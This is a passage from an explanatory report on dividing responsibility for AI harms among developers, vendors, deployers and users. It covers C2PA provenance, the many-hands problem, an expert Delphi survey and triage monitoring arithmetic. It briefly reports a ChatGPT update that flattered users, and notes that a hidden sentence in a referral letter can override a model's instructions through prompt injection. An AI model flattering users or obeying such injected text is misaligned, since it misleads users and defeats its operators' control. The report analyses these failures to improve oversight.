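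The objection also doesn't address the other harms, since a news site can lose income and a moderator can lose a weekend even if no reader believes anything false. Most of the reassuring evidence also dates from 2024 or earlier. An AP-NORC poll found that by October 2026, 21% of American adults had used AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, or planned to.

### Content provenance

One response to fakes is to attach to each image or video a record of where it came from. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. It works only if several companies support it and readers check the record.

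When an AI system generates a video, its software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The software writes a record that includes the hash and states that AI made the video, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. If a social media platform compresses the video, the old hash no longer matches, so the platform has to add a signed entry explaining what it did. An app then has to show the result in a way that viewers notice.

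| Actor | What has to happen | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or application vendor | The software signs every file it generates | People who run open-weight models themselves can leave this step out |
| Platform | It keeps the record and displays a label | Uploading often removes the record, and a screenshot never has one |
| Reader | They see the label and know what it means | Labels are easy to miss, and most genuine images have no record either |

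Platforms have been the weakest part of the system for labeling AI-generated video. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's generator Sora to eight platforms, with the C2PA record that OpenAI had attached still in place. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see it.

How much one actor can do to help viewers recognise AI videos depends on what the others do. Suppose generators sign 80% of AI videos, platforms keep the record for half of those, and one viewer in five notices the label. A viewer then recognises an AI video by its label 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). With the other two rates unchanged, this would rise to 10% if generators signed every video, 16% if platforms kept every record, and 40% if every viewer noticed the label.

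Watermarks partly solve the problem. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a pattern in the image itself that can survive compression and screenshots. Someone still has to run a detector for the pattern, and a platform would need one for every developer's watermark. Shared databases like those platforms use to block known abuse images don't help with newly made videos.

Even an intact provenance record shows only who signed a file, not whether what it depicts is true. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a way to make it sign an image it had not taken. Keeping a record attached to ordinary text is harder, because anyone can copy the words without it.

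Signing genuine photographs may eventually be more useful than labelling fakes, because an honest news agency wants to keep the signature attached, while a forger wants to remove the label. But a missing signature is a warning only if readers expect one. As long as few cameras and newspapers sign their pictures, an unsigned photograph of a flood is probably genuine, and each newspaper gains little by being among the first to sign.

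## What shared responsibility means and whether it weakens accountability

A viewer recognises an AI video by its label only if a developer, a platform and the viewer each act. Companies and governments often call this "shared responsibility", but the term commits nobody to anything until someone explains how the responsibility is divided.

People use it in at least four ways. Suppose that after an update, the triage assistant starts to underrate chest pain in older women.

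| Meaning | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | The developer tests the model, the vendor tests the product, and each hospital checks its own patients' outcomes | Each organisation answers for its own task and no other |
| One joint duty | The developer, the vendor and the hospitals must together ensure that the assistant rates chest pain correctly | Each answers for the whole failure, even if its part was small |
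| A leader with helpers | The vendor monitors safety, and the others must give it the data it needs | The vendor answers first, and the others answer if they withheld help |
| General concern | Everyone agrees that patient safety matters | Nobody in particular answers |

Separate duties are the easiest to check, but a fault can go unnoticed even when every hospital does its own task properly. Suppose each hospital sees ten older women with chest pain in a week, and the assistant now underrates 10% of them instead of the usual 2%. A typical hospital gets one error, which proves little, because 18% of hospitals would get at least one in a normal week. Across all 40 hospitals there are 40 errors instead of eight, which would alarm anyone who saw the total.

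A joint duty formally closes the gap because it makes every party responsible for the total. But it also holds a small hospital responsible for a fault it could not have found. Giving the vendor lead responsibility works better in this case, provided the hospitals are required to send it their patients' outcomes. (The later section on law covers joint and several liability, a rule about who pays damages.)

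### The model borrowed from cloud computing

The phrase "shared responsibility" came to AI from cloud security. When companies first moved their computing to rented machines, they were unsure whether they or the cloud supplier would be to blame for a breach. As Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* explains, the industry divided the responsibility between them. The supplier handles security "of" the cloud, meaning the hardware and the software that runs it. The customer handles security "in" the cloud, meaning its own data, accounts, settings and applications. A hospital is therefore at fault if it leaves a folder of patient records open to the public, while the supplier is at fault if an intruder gets in through a weakness in its hardware.

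The division of responsibility depends on the service. A customer that rents bare machines has to secure nearly everything it puts on them, while one that rents a finished application mainly controls who logs in and what they enter. Security Boulevard proposes a similar division for AI. The company behind a finished chatbot would secure the whole platform. The company behind a tool that accepts plug-ins would limit what plug-ins can do, and customers would choose them carefully. An organisation that builds its own agents on someone else's model would be responsible for the design of its system, and the model's developer would be responsible for the integrity of the model.

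The article was written by an employee of a company that looks for security flaws in AI tools. It reports that AI vendors almost always replied that the flaws were outside the scope of their security programmes. This is one company's experience, and the company has an interest in being taken seriously. But with an agreed division of responsibility, both sides would at least have known who was responsible for each flaw.

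The analogy works for passwords, storage and access rights, which AI products have too. It fails for the model's output. A storage folder is either open or closed, and a log can record who opened it. A triage suggestion depends on the model's training, the vendor's instructions and the nurse's notes together. Suppose the error rate for chest pain is 2%. It stays there if only the developer changes the model or only the vendor changes the instructions, but it rises to 10% if both do. Either company could remove the whole increase by undoing its change, so each is fully a cause of it, and no test can divide the increase between them.

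Responsibility for security is also harder to divide. A language model receives the vendor's instructions and all other text through the same channel, so a sentence hidden in a referral letter may override those instructions. Such attacks, called prompt injection, were among the flaws that vendors described as out of scope.

Systemic risks create a further difficulty because the cloud model divides work between a supplier and a customer who have a contract. The patient has no contract with either, and a vendor and a developer have no reason to mention the developer's other customers in theirs. Forty hospitals could each carry out every duty in such an agreement and still lose their AI assistants at the same time.

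### Many hands, and the person nearest the accident

The main philosophical objection to sharing responsibility is that when many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) credits the political theorist Dennis Thompson with naming this the problem of many hands in 1980.

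Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, criticises the two usual ways of assigning blame. Blaming individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats its careful and careless members alike. Both approaches are unfair and weaken people's reasons to take care.

When an outcome has many contributors, each can also offer the excuse, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Any of the 10,000 employers that each hired one fewer trainee could say this. Thompson points out that if the excuse clears one of them, it clears them all, and nobody is responsible. He would still count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had the others not been there. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but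 still possible to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well.

Thompson concedes that even after everyone at fault has received their share of the blame, the harm may be far greater than all their faults put together. The missing trainee jobs are an extreme case, because the employers may have done nothing wrong.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that the term "many hands" tends to blur. In a responsibility void, people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. When responsibility is fragmented, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the triage case, an update made the model phrase uncertainty more cautiously, and the vendor's software then treated the cautious wording as a sign of low urgency. If the developer gave no warning of the change and the vendor never tested its software on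 the new version, responsibility is fragmented, and each is accountable for a specific failure. It would be a void only if neither could reasonably have done better. Braham and van Hees think writers conclude too quickly that nobody is responsible, and that seems right in the triage case.

When blame is hard to place, it may also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them, and found that responsibility could fall on a human who had little control over what the system did. While a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business.

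The 2018 Uber crash comes close to this pattern. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency braking, yet prosecutors charged only the safety driver. The case against her had some basis, since she had been looking at her phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but convicting her did not address the disabled braking.

A triage nurse is in a similar position. The records will show that she accepted the AI assistant's suggestion, but not that she had two minutes for the patient and no way of knowing the assistant had become worse that week.

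### Duties that end up with users

Some critics believe companies encourage this. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, cite the line under ChatGPT's answers that warns of mistakes and asks users to check important information. They argue that it leaves users to verify the answers, although the product's confident tone discourages them from doing so. They also object to similar notices from the AI companion apps Character.ai and Replika. In their view, if an app is misleading enough to need a warning, its maker should explain why teenagers can use it freely.

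They hold users partly responsible, and agree that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited cases that an AI had made up. But they worry that public debate can cover only a limited number of arguments, and that those about individual behaviour crowd out those about rules for companies. They base this on research into climate debates.

Several of their examples, however, involve criticism that could have arisen without any action by AI companies. Fans criticised Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, and journalists wrote about students who cheat. A warning to users can also be sensible. It shifts a duty onto them when the company offers it instead of a fix it could make, or when users cannot follow it.

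Whether users can check an AI system's suggestions often depends on how much time they have. Suppose an emergency department uses an AI assistant to suggest how urgently each patient needs care. The department sees 150 patients a day, and a nurse needs four minutes to judge a patient's urgency without looking at the suggestion. Checking every suggestion properly would take ten hours of nursing time a day. If the hospital bought the assistant to save that time, nurses cannot do what a contract requires when it makes them responsible for checking every suggestion.

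The Center for American Progress's *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly* argues that weak oversight lets developers pass the job of protecting users to the companies that build on their models. It proposes legal obligations for both.

### Naming the duty and its holder

Thompson responds to his own problem by assigning responsibility for preventing future failures. After a failure, he argues, investigators should separate individual errors from faults in how the organisation worked. Specific people should then be responsible for monitoring the organisation's structure and changing it, or recommending changes, so that next time it is clear who failed to act. He admits the irony that this adds more hands, but says they have "more precisely defined responsibilities".

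Thompson contrasts this with the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which recommended reforms at the FBI, the CIA and elsewhere but declined to judge any individual. One of its chairmen later explained that naming culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks that leaving individuals out gives future officials poor guidance. But witnesses may talk more freely when nobody is looking for a culprit. Assigning duties in advance eases this conflict somewhat, because an inquiry no longer has to work out whose job it was.

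For AI, a duty can survive being shared if the arrangement settles four things: what has to be done, who does it, what would prove that they did it, and who acts if they don't. Here is how the vendor's leading role in the chest-pain case might look:

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| The duty | Compare the assistant's suggestions with patients' later diagnoses, every week for a month after each update |
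| The holder | The vendor's head of clinical safety, who has the authority to withdraw an update |
| The evidence | A weekly report to all 40 hospitals, with the number of cases compared and the error rate for each group of patients |
| If the holder fails | If a report is three days late, hospitals stop using the assistant for chest pain and tell the regulator |

Giving a safety officer the authority to withdraw an update matters as much as naming one. An officer who can only write memos would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Thompson adds that overseers should be independent and well informed, and warns that these can conflict, because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends in it. The vendor's officer knows the product but works for the company that sells it, which is a reason to send the figures to the hospitals as well.

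Adding a second check can let more errors through if it makes each checker less careful. Two people who each catch 90% of errors will together miss only 1% if they work independently. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 60%, together they miss 16%, which is more than the 10% one careful person would miss alone. A second check is therefore worth having only if someone measures each check separately.

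### What 272 experts thought

Agreeing that someone must hold a responsibility does not settle who should hold it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries a version of this question. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

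The survey covered 24 risks. Except when naming their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They considered seven types of actor: developers of general-purpose models, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations), users and affected people. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a deployer may use AI inside its own organisation or build it into products for customers. The hospitals and the triage vendor could therefore both count as deployers.

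Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility by three things:

- obligation: how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk
- capability: how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence: how far it causes or contributes to the harm

Experts combined these into one score from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They also scored each actor's vulnerability, meaning its exposure to the risk and how much harm it would suffer.

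General-purpose developers had median responsibility scores of 4 to 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance bodies scored in that range for most of them. Affected people mostly scored 2 to 3. Vulnerability scores showed the opposite pattern, with users and affected people at 4 to 5 for nearly every risk. Both kinds of developer typically scored 3 to 4 for vulnerability, and infrastructure providers mostly scored 2. Responsibility is less clear for the actors in between. Saeri and colleagues describe users as moderately responsible at most in one passage, but in another they describe users, deployers and infrastructure providers as having "moderate to high" responsibility for many risks.

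In their comments, experts who rated developers most responsible argued that developers choose the design and default settings that shape everything downstream. Several experts disagreed about particular risks. One held that deployers are primarily responsible for privacy, because they decide what data to collect, how long to keep it and what to promise users. Another compared job losses from AI with the decline of coal mining, where nobody expects solar cell makers to look after the miners. On this view, a call centre that replaces its staff with a chatbot owes them something, but the chatbot's maker does not. A third said that holding toolmakers responsible for every misuse would leave the world with blunt knives. Who should be responsible apparently depends on the risk, even if developers score high on average.

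Three of the 24 risks are especially relevant to systemic harm. Power centralisation overlaps with market concentration, and false information overlaps with damage to public knowledge. The third, competitive dynamics, is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), for the five years to 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

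| Risk | Experts in the area | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures (95% interval) | With practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three. Practical measures cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the danger from power centralisation by only about 40%. One expert attributed this to the companies developing AI also being best placed to profit from it, which makes centralisation hard to reverse by technical means. An actor can therefore be highly responsible for a risk but have a strong incentive not to reduce it.

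Saeri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. Giving duties to several actors can provide defence in depth, where one catches what another misses, but it can also create an "accountability sink", where many share responsibility and no one takes it. They recommend that primary responsibility stay with general-purpose developers and governance bodies, with everyone else adding further layers of protection. They also note that this could fail, because competition tempts developers to cut corners and to press governments for weaker rules, which could weaken both of the groups the experts rely on most at the same time.

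### How far to trust the ratings

The probabilities are the weakest part of the study. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, who may worry more than most and tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The threshold for catastrophe also gives odd results in some cases. As one expert noted, if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were thriving overall.

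Each responsibility score is a single number, so a 4 may mean that an actor ought to act, that it is able to, or that it causes the harm. A regulator and a developer could both score 4 for different reasons. Agreement was strongest at the extremes, on who is primarily responsible, and weaker on who is moderately so. Consensus was also defined fairly loosely. It required a majority of experts to choose the median and at least 90% to be within one point of it, so people who answered 3 and 5 could both belong to a consensus on 4. Saeri and colleagues add that the remaining disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, and more data would not settle it.

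Of the experts whose type of employer is known, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at leading AI companies, so the groups assigned the most responsibility made up a small part of the panel. Many of the panellists are also authors of the paper. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which employs two of the authors, paid for the study, and a bank that uses AI has some reason to want developers to carry the main duty. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data, analysis or reporting, and that no author with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis.

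None of the study's 24 risks is specifically about organisations failing together because they share a model. The closest category covers failures that spread among interacting AI systems. The study is therefore good evidence that specialists reject an equal division of responsibility, but much weaker evidence about who should prevent 40 triage assistants from failing at once.

### Unequal, named and checkable duties

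General concern cannot answer the many-hands objection, because it gives nobody a specific task that they could fail to perform. A joint duty may help an injured patient get compensation, but it doesn't tell a hospital manager what to do day to day. To be useful, shared responsibility should mean that each actor has its own duties, and that a named leader takes charge of any task that no single organisation has enough information to do alone. These duties will be unequal because the actors have unequal power. A nurse's only duty might be to report a suggestion that looks wrong.

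Harms like the missing trainee jobs can still happen when every company has done everything asked of it. Only a government can count jobs across the whole economy and respond, for instance by subsidising traineeships, so it has to hold the leading duty. Like the vendor's duty, this one needs a named holder and published evidence. A labour ministry could publish the number of first jobs every quarter and commit in advance to acting if it falls below a set level. If the ministry then does nothing, parliament and voters can see that it has broken its own rule.

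## Dividing the duties among developers, deployers and users

Unequal duties need a basis, or each company will argue that they belong to the next company in the supply chain. Useful criteria are whether an actor can change the outcome, whether it can detect the problem, how much of a burden acting would be, and whether it would benefit from ignoring the problem.

### Control, knowledge, cost and independence

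The argument for starting with control comes partly from criminology. *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies that field to AI agents that misbehave, and assigns the duty of prevention to whoever controls the offender, the target or the setting, regardless of their intentions. Having this duty does not imply blame. A hospital should keep paper triage forms for outages because it can, even though an outage would be somebody else's fault.

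An actor that controls an AI system can do little about a problem it doesn't know exists. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by Fraser and Suzor that accountability makes sense only if one organisation has both knowledge and control, which is rare in an AI value chain. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility by what each actor contributes to the risk, knows, controls and can prevent, though the company using the AI would still answer first to its regulator. Knowledge is easier to share than control. A hospital can send its results to a developer, but the developer can't easily give a hospital the power to correct the model. An actor that controls a system but can't see how it performs therefore usually needs to receive reports rather than be exempted from responsibility.

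The cost test comes from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI. It places the burden on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. Suppose a fault in a model affects 1,000 vendors, and each could work around it for €5,000, or €5 million in all. If the developer can correct the model for €2 million, the developer should fix it. If the fault affects only 100 vendors, the workarounds cost €500,000 and the vendors should bear the duty. But the other parties should also face consequences for the harm, because when several parties could each reduce it, any that the rules leave out will tend to do too little.

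Independence matters most for monitoring. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who assign regulatory tasks by independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. Companies usually have the capacity and much of the expertise, but they have a stake in the result. A vendor may be the best organisation to calculate its product's error rate, but it probably shouldn't be the only one to see the figure.

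### When the tests point to different actors

Only Anthropic could repair the bugs that weakened Claude's answers in August and September 2025, but much of the evidence was in its customers' conversations. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which kept them from examining the answers they needed. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but its tests missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

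Letting engineers read all conversations would have given Anthropic, which had control of the system, the knowledge it lacked, but users would have lost privacy that hospital patients in particular shouldn't have to give up. Leaving detection to users would also have failed, because each user saw only their own conversations and Anthropic at first couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

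The duty can be split between customers, who send examples they are willing to share, and the developer, which has to investigate them. Someone outside the company checks how quickly the developer investigates, because a developer benefits when complaints look like random errors.

### Developers

Only the developer can test a model before anyone depends on it, and it has to test changes together as well as separately. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that several changes in the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users had looked beneficial separately but may have caused the flattery together. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and users in a small trial had liked the model. The company has since promised to block a launch over such behaviour even when the measured results look good.

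Releasing an update in stages limits the harm only if each stage lasts long enough for the developer to learn something from it. OpenAI began this release on a Thursday and finished it on Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. If OpenAI had given the update to only 5% of users by then, it would have spared the other 95%. But a slower release would not have helped if OpenAI had kept measuring only whether users liked the answers.

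Vendors need time to test replacements for the models they rely on. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 20 July 2026 that it would remove some older audio models on 20 January 2027, giving customers six months' notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Suppose the triage vendor needs two months to adapt and test its product on a new model, and two more for regulatory approval. Six months' notice would be enough, but 60 days would leave the 40 hospitals without an assistant for about two months unless the vendor had a fallback ready.

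Developers need to announce small changes too. OpenAI expected the flattering update to have a subtle effect, so it didn't announce it. It now promises to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These notices have to be specific to be useful. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's report on a discussion in Singapore, notes that developers want to protect trade secrets, while deployers who are unsure what the rules require may demand more information than they need. One page would be enough for the triage vendor if it gave the version, the date, what changed, the results on medical questions and the known weaknesses.

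Developers also need a channel for reports and someone to answer them. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* thanks the people who sent specific reports or posted reproducible examples, and says they made the repairs possible. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and others said they felt "gaslit" (Fortune, 2026). A developer could at least commit to saying by a set date whether it has found a fault.

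### Application vendors

The faults in Claude Code were in the product, not the underlying model, so Anthropic was in the position of an application vendor. One was a new standing instruction that included a 100-word limit on final answers unless the task needed more. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but performance later fell by 3% on one test in a broader set, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. A triage vendor could do similar damage with one sentence telling the model to keep its reasons short.

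Vendors can catch many such faults with regression tests, which rerun old cases after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests that a company write down what its product must do, group the test cases by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and hold back an update that fails in any group. For a tool that writes software, the rules might require 95% of database programs to pass their tests and allow no security violations.

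The grouping matters because an average can hide a dangerous change. Suppose a triage vendor has 900 ordinary test cases and 100 cases of chest pain. An update raises accuracy on the ordinary cases from 90% to 93% and lowers it on chest pain from 95% to 85%. Overall accuracy rises from 90.5% to 92.2%, but the number of misjudged chest pain cases rises from 5 to 15.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, and found that database and login functions stayed stable while formatted output varied more. One program passed all its tests with Claude Sonnet 4 but failed one of them the next day. The developer may have changed the model without disclosing it, or the model's answers may simply vary from run to run. The trial was small, and they admit they set the pass marks by intuition.

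*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how far an update has changed a system's decisions. It is the share of test requests for which the old and new versions choose different outcomes:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

Suppose the triage vendor runs 1,000 past emergencies through both versions. The old version missed 50. The new one catches 5 of those but misses 25 others, for a total of 70. The versions differ on 30 of the 1,000 cases, so D is 3%, and a clinician could read all 30 in a day or two. D doesn't distinguish better decisions from worse ones, and it doesn't count a change in the stated reasons if the urgency level stays the same.

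*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using fixed model versions where they exist and rerunning the tests after even a minor update. For vendors of medical products, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds that a developer's update can alter a product without any change to the vendor's code, and that a large enough shift may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

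A vendor can hold back an update only if the developer allows it. If the developer changes the model without changing its name, the vendor's tests detect the change only after patients have been exposed to it. The vendor then needs a fallback model that has recently passed the same tests.

### Deployers

A hospital has to find out whether the product suits its own patients and staff, but testing every possible model would be unrealistic. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes the same problem at banks. New models arrive too fast, each test costs money, and a bank has to complete security and supplier checks before it can try a model on internal data. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, instead combines scores from 452 public tests into ratings of 288 models for different areas of banking. The ratings are for preliminary screening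 and don't replace a bank's own checks. They could also add to systemic risk, since banks that all draw up their shortlists from the same ratings could end up with the same few models.

The hospital's task is smaller, because it has one product and one use to test. It could run the assistant for a month without showing nurses the suggestions, then compare them with the patients' diagnoses. With 50 emergencies in that month, it would probably notice if the assistant missed 20% of them instead of the promised 5%, but it would not notice if the assistant missed 7%.

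Human review works only if the reviewer has visibility, expertise, authority and the practical capacity to act, the conditions Reed and colleagues list. A nurse, for example, must see what the AI's suggestion was based on, know when to doubt it, be free to override it without asking a manager, and have the time to do so. A hospital can check all this in training sessions by including invented patients with wrong suggestions and counting how many the nurses correct.

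Reed and colleagues observe that a company that does little monitoring can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors carefully collects evidence that it knew of a problem and should have acted. A duty to report the same measurements every week, whatever the results, reduces the advantage of not monitoring, because failing to report is itself a breach.

The hospital also needs an exit plan that staff have practised. It should cover the paper forms, how to export the hospital's data and the contractual right to leave.

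### Users

It is fair to expect a nurse to look at the patient as well as the screen and to report a suggestion that seems wrong, but not to notice a gradual decline in the system's performance. If 20 nurses share the hospital's 50 emergencies a month, each sees two or three. A rise in the miss rate from 5% to 7% gives each nurse one extra miss every 20 months, and she may never learn that patient's diagnosis.

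Disclosure takes users less effort than checking and can be just as useful. If the nurse records whether she followed the assistant's suggestion, investigators can later separate her errors from the assistant's. Someone who publishes an AI-written article can say so, which helps readers judge it and helps developers leave it out of training data.

Users should be able to complain easily, but they don't owe a company unpaid testing, and patients owe even less. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues warned that giving responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". A patient should have the right, but not the duty, to ask for a review.

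### What the roles leave uncovered

The next table sets these duties against the three systemic harms. Some of them are already legal obligations, which the next section covers.

| Role | Correlated failure | Market concentration | Harm to public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release updates in stages; warn all customers of a fault | Give long notice before retiring a model; make it easy to leave | Sign generated media; link clearly to sources; correct repeated errors |
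| Application vendor | Test every update; keep a fallback on separate infrastructure | Make the product work with two models; name the model it uses | Keep provenance records and source links intact |
| Deployer | Practise working without the system; report outcomes | Require a tested way out | Check what it publishes and disclose AI's part in it |
| User | Report suggestions that look wrong | Almost nothing | Check important claims before passing them on |
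| **No role covers** | Counting how many critical services share a model; combining results from rival vendors | Keeping enough independent suppliers in the market | Paying for the reporting and observation that AI answers draw on |

The tasks in the last row require information about a whole market or power over it. A developer knows how many customers it has but often does not know which of them are emergency departments. No vendor has a reason to show its error rates to a competitor. Unless someone assigns these tasks to a public authority or a joint body, they will remain undone even if every actor in the table does its duty.

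### A small change across 40 hospitals

Suppose the triage assistant rates 5% of emergencies too low, and an update raises that share to 7%. A hospital with 50 relevant emergencies a month would then have an average of 3.5 rated too low each month, up from 2.5.

Chance makes the monthly count vary anyway. With n cases and a miss rate of p, the usual size of that variation, the standard deviation, is

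√(np(1 − p))

For one hospital, the standard deviation is about 1.5 misses, so one extra miss is only 0.65 standard deviations. When hospitals pool their figures, the extra misses grow in proportion to the number of cases, but the chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

| Who counts | Emergencies a month | Misses at 5% | Misses at 7% | Standard deviation at 5% | Increase in standard deviations |
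|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hospital | 50 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| 10 hospitals | 500 | 25 | 35 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| 40 hospitals | 2,000 | 100 | 140 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

A hospital that raised the alarm at four misses in a month would raise a false alarm in 24% of ordinary months and no alarm in more than half of the bad ones. Across all 40 hospitals, 140 misses would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 10,000. A single hospital would need 40 months to collect as much evidence as the group collects in one, and the vendor would probably have changed the model again by then.

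Pooling depends on a series of messages, and each sender holds something that the recipient lacks.

| From | To | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Vendor | The version, what changed, known weaknesses | Before the update |
| Vendor | Hospitals | The date of the switch and the test results | Before the update |
| Nurse | Hospital | Whether she followed the suggestion, and anything odd | During the shift |
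| Hospital | Vendor and an independent body | Number of emergencies and number missed, for each version | Every week, even if there were no misses |
| Vendor | Hospitals, developer and regulator | The pooled miss rate, with anonymised examples | Every week, and at once if the rate jumps |
| Developer | All other vendors that use the model | A warning, then the correction | As soon as it confirms the fault |

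Hospitals with no complaints also have to report. If only those with four or more misses sent in their figures, the pooled miss rate would be about 9% even in a normal month. The independent body receives the figures directly so that the vendor can't withhold them (a later section looks at organisations that could do this). The warning to other vendors is the easiest message to forget because the people drafting the triage vendor's contract have no reason to mention them, although the patients their systems serve face the same fault.

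The calculation assumes that hospitals define a missed emergency the same way and that nothing else has changed. A wave of unusual flu cases could also raise the miss rate. The vendor can guard against this by updating only 20 hospitals at first and comparing them with the rest. After a month, the updated group would have about 70 misses and the other group 50. That difference is only about 1.9 standard deviations, so the evidence builds more slowly, but half as many patients are exposed to the update in the meantime.

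Even perfect pooling shows only that something is wrong. The vendor still has to find out whether the cause is its own instructions, the model or the way nurses have started to use the product.

### Whether to start with the model or its use

Researchers disagree about where governments should concentrate their efforts. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) think it sensible to start with the companies that train the models, because these generally have the money and means to reduce risks. The companies that modify those models are numerous, varied and spread around the world, and they may lack the information to judge what they have changed, but they can remove the developer's safeguards.

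Williams and colleagues therefore want rules that require developers to guard against such modifications, along with voluntary guidance for everyone. They would place direct duties on modifiers only where modifiers can still raise a risk to an unacceptable level. They warn that developers might respond by restricting harmless modifications too. Their argument doesn't cover a hospital that uses a product without modifying it.

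Norhashim reports a similar view from the Singapore discussion, that developers are often best placed to make systemic changes after a systemic failure. Google's charitable arm paid for the event, but this conclusion hardly favours Google, which develops models itself.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends working backwards from a harm to the places where someone could prevent it. Under its approach, deployers should deal with harms from their own uses, not systemic risks, and outside experts should help decide what to do. Its main example is sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. People who assemble training data can remove such images once for every model that uses the data. Developers can block the output, but they need help from groups that work with victims to decide what counts as abuse. Websites can take down images that get through.

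Each side is convincing about a different kind of harm. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous wherever they appear, so the developer should block them. But a suggestion that a patient can wait two hours may be safe in a hospital where nurses recheck the waiting room every 20 minutes and dangerous in one where nobody does. The developer can't know which kind of hospital will use the model, and no test of the model alone would reveal the danger.

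Neither approach deals fully with the rise from 5% to 7%. The developer can correct the model but doesn't see the patients' diagnoses, and a hospital concerned only with its own use has no reason to look beyond its 50 cases. The essay calls for outside experts, citing specialists at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States who identify abuse images and share digital fingerprints of them so that many companies can block the same images automatically. Independent emergency doctors could similarly maintain a set of difficult triage cases for every vendor to run before an update. They would have to keep replacing the cases, because developers might train on them.

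Using outside experts can be expensive, however. The essay cites an estimate by Stein and colleagues that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced models in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States.

### When AI agents choose their own steps

The division of duties described so far assumes that someone can say in advance what a product will do and who is operating it. This is harder with AI agents, which plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the user sets, from the solution, which the agent works out, possibly using other agents and tools. A hospital that tells an agent to shorten the queue may not expect it to rebook patients through another company's software.

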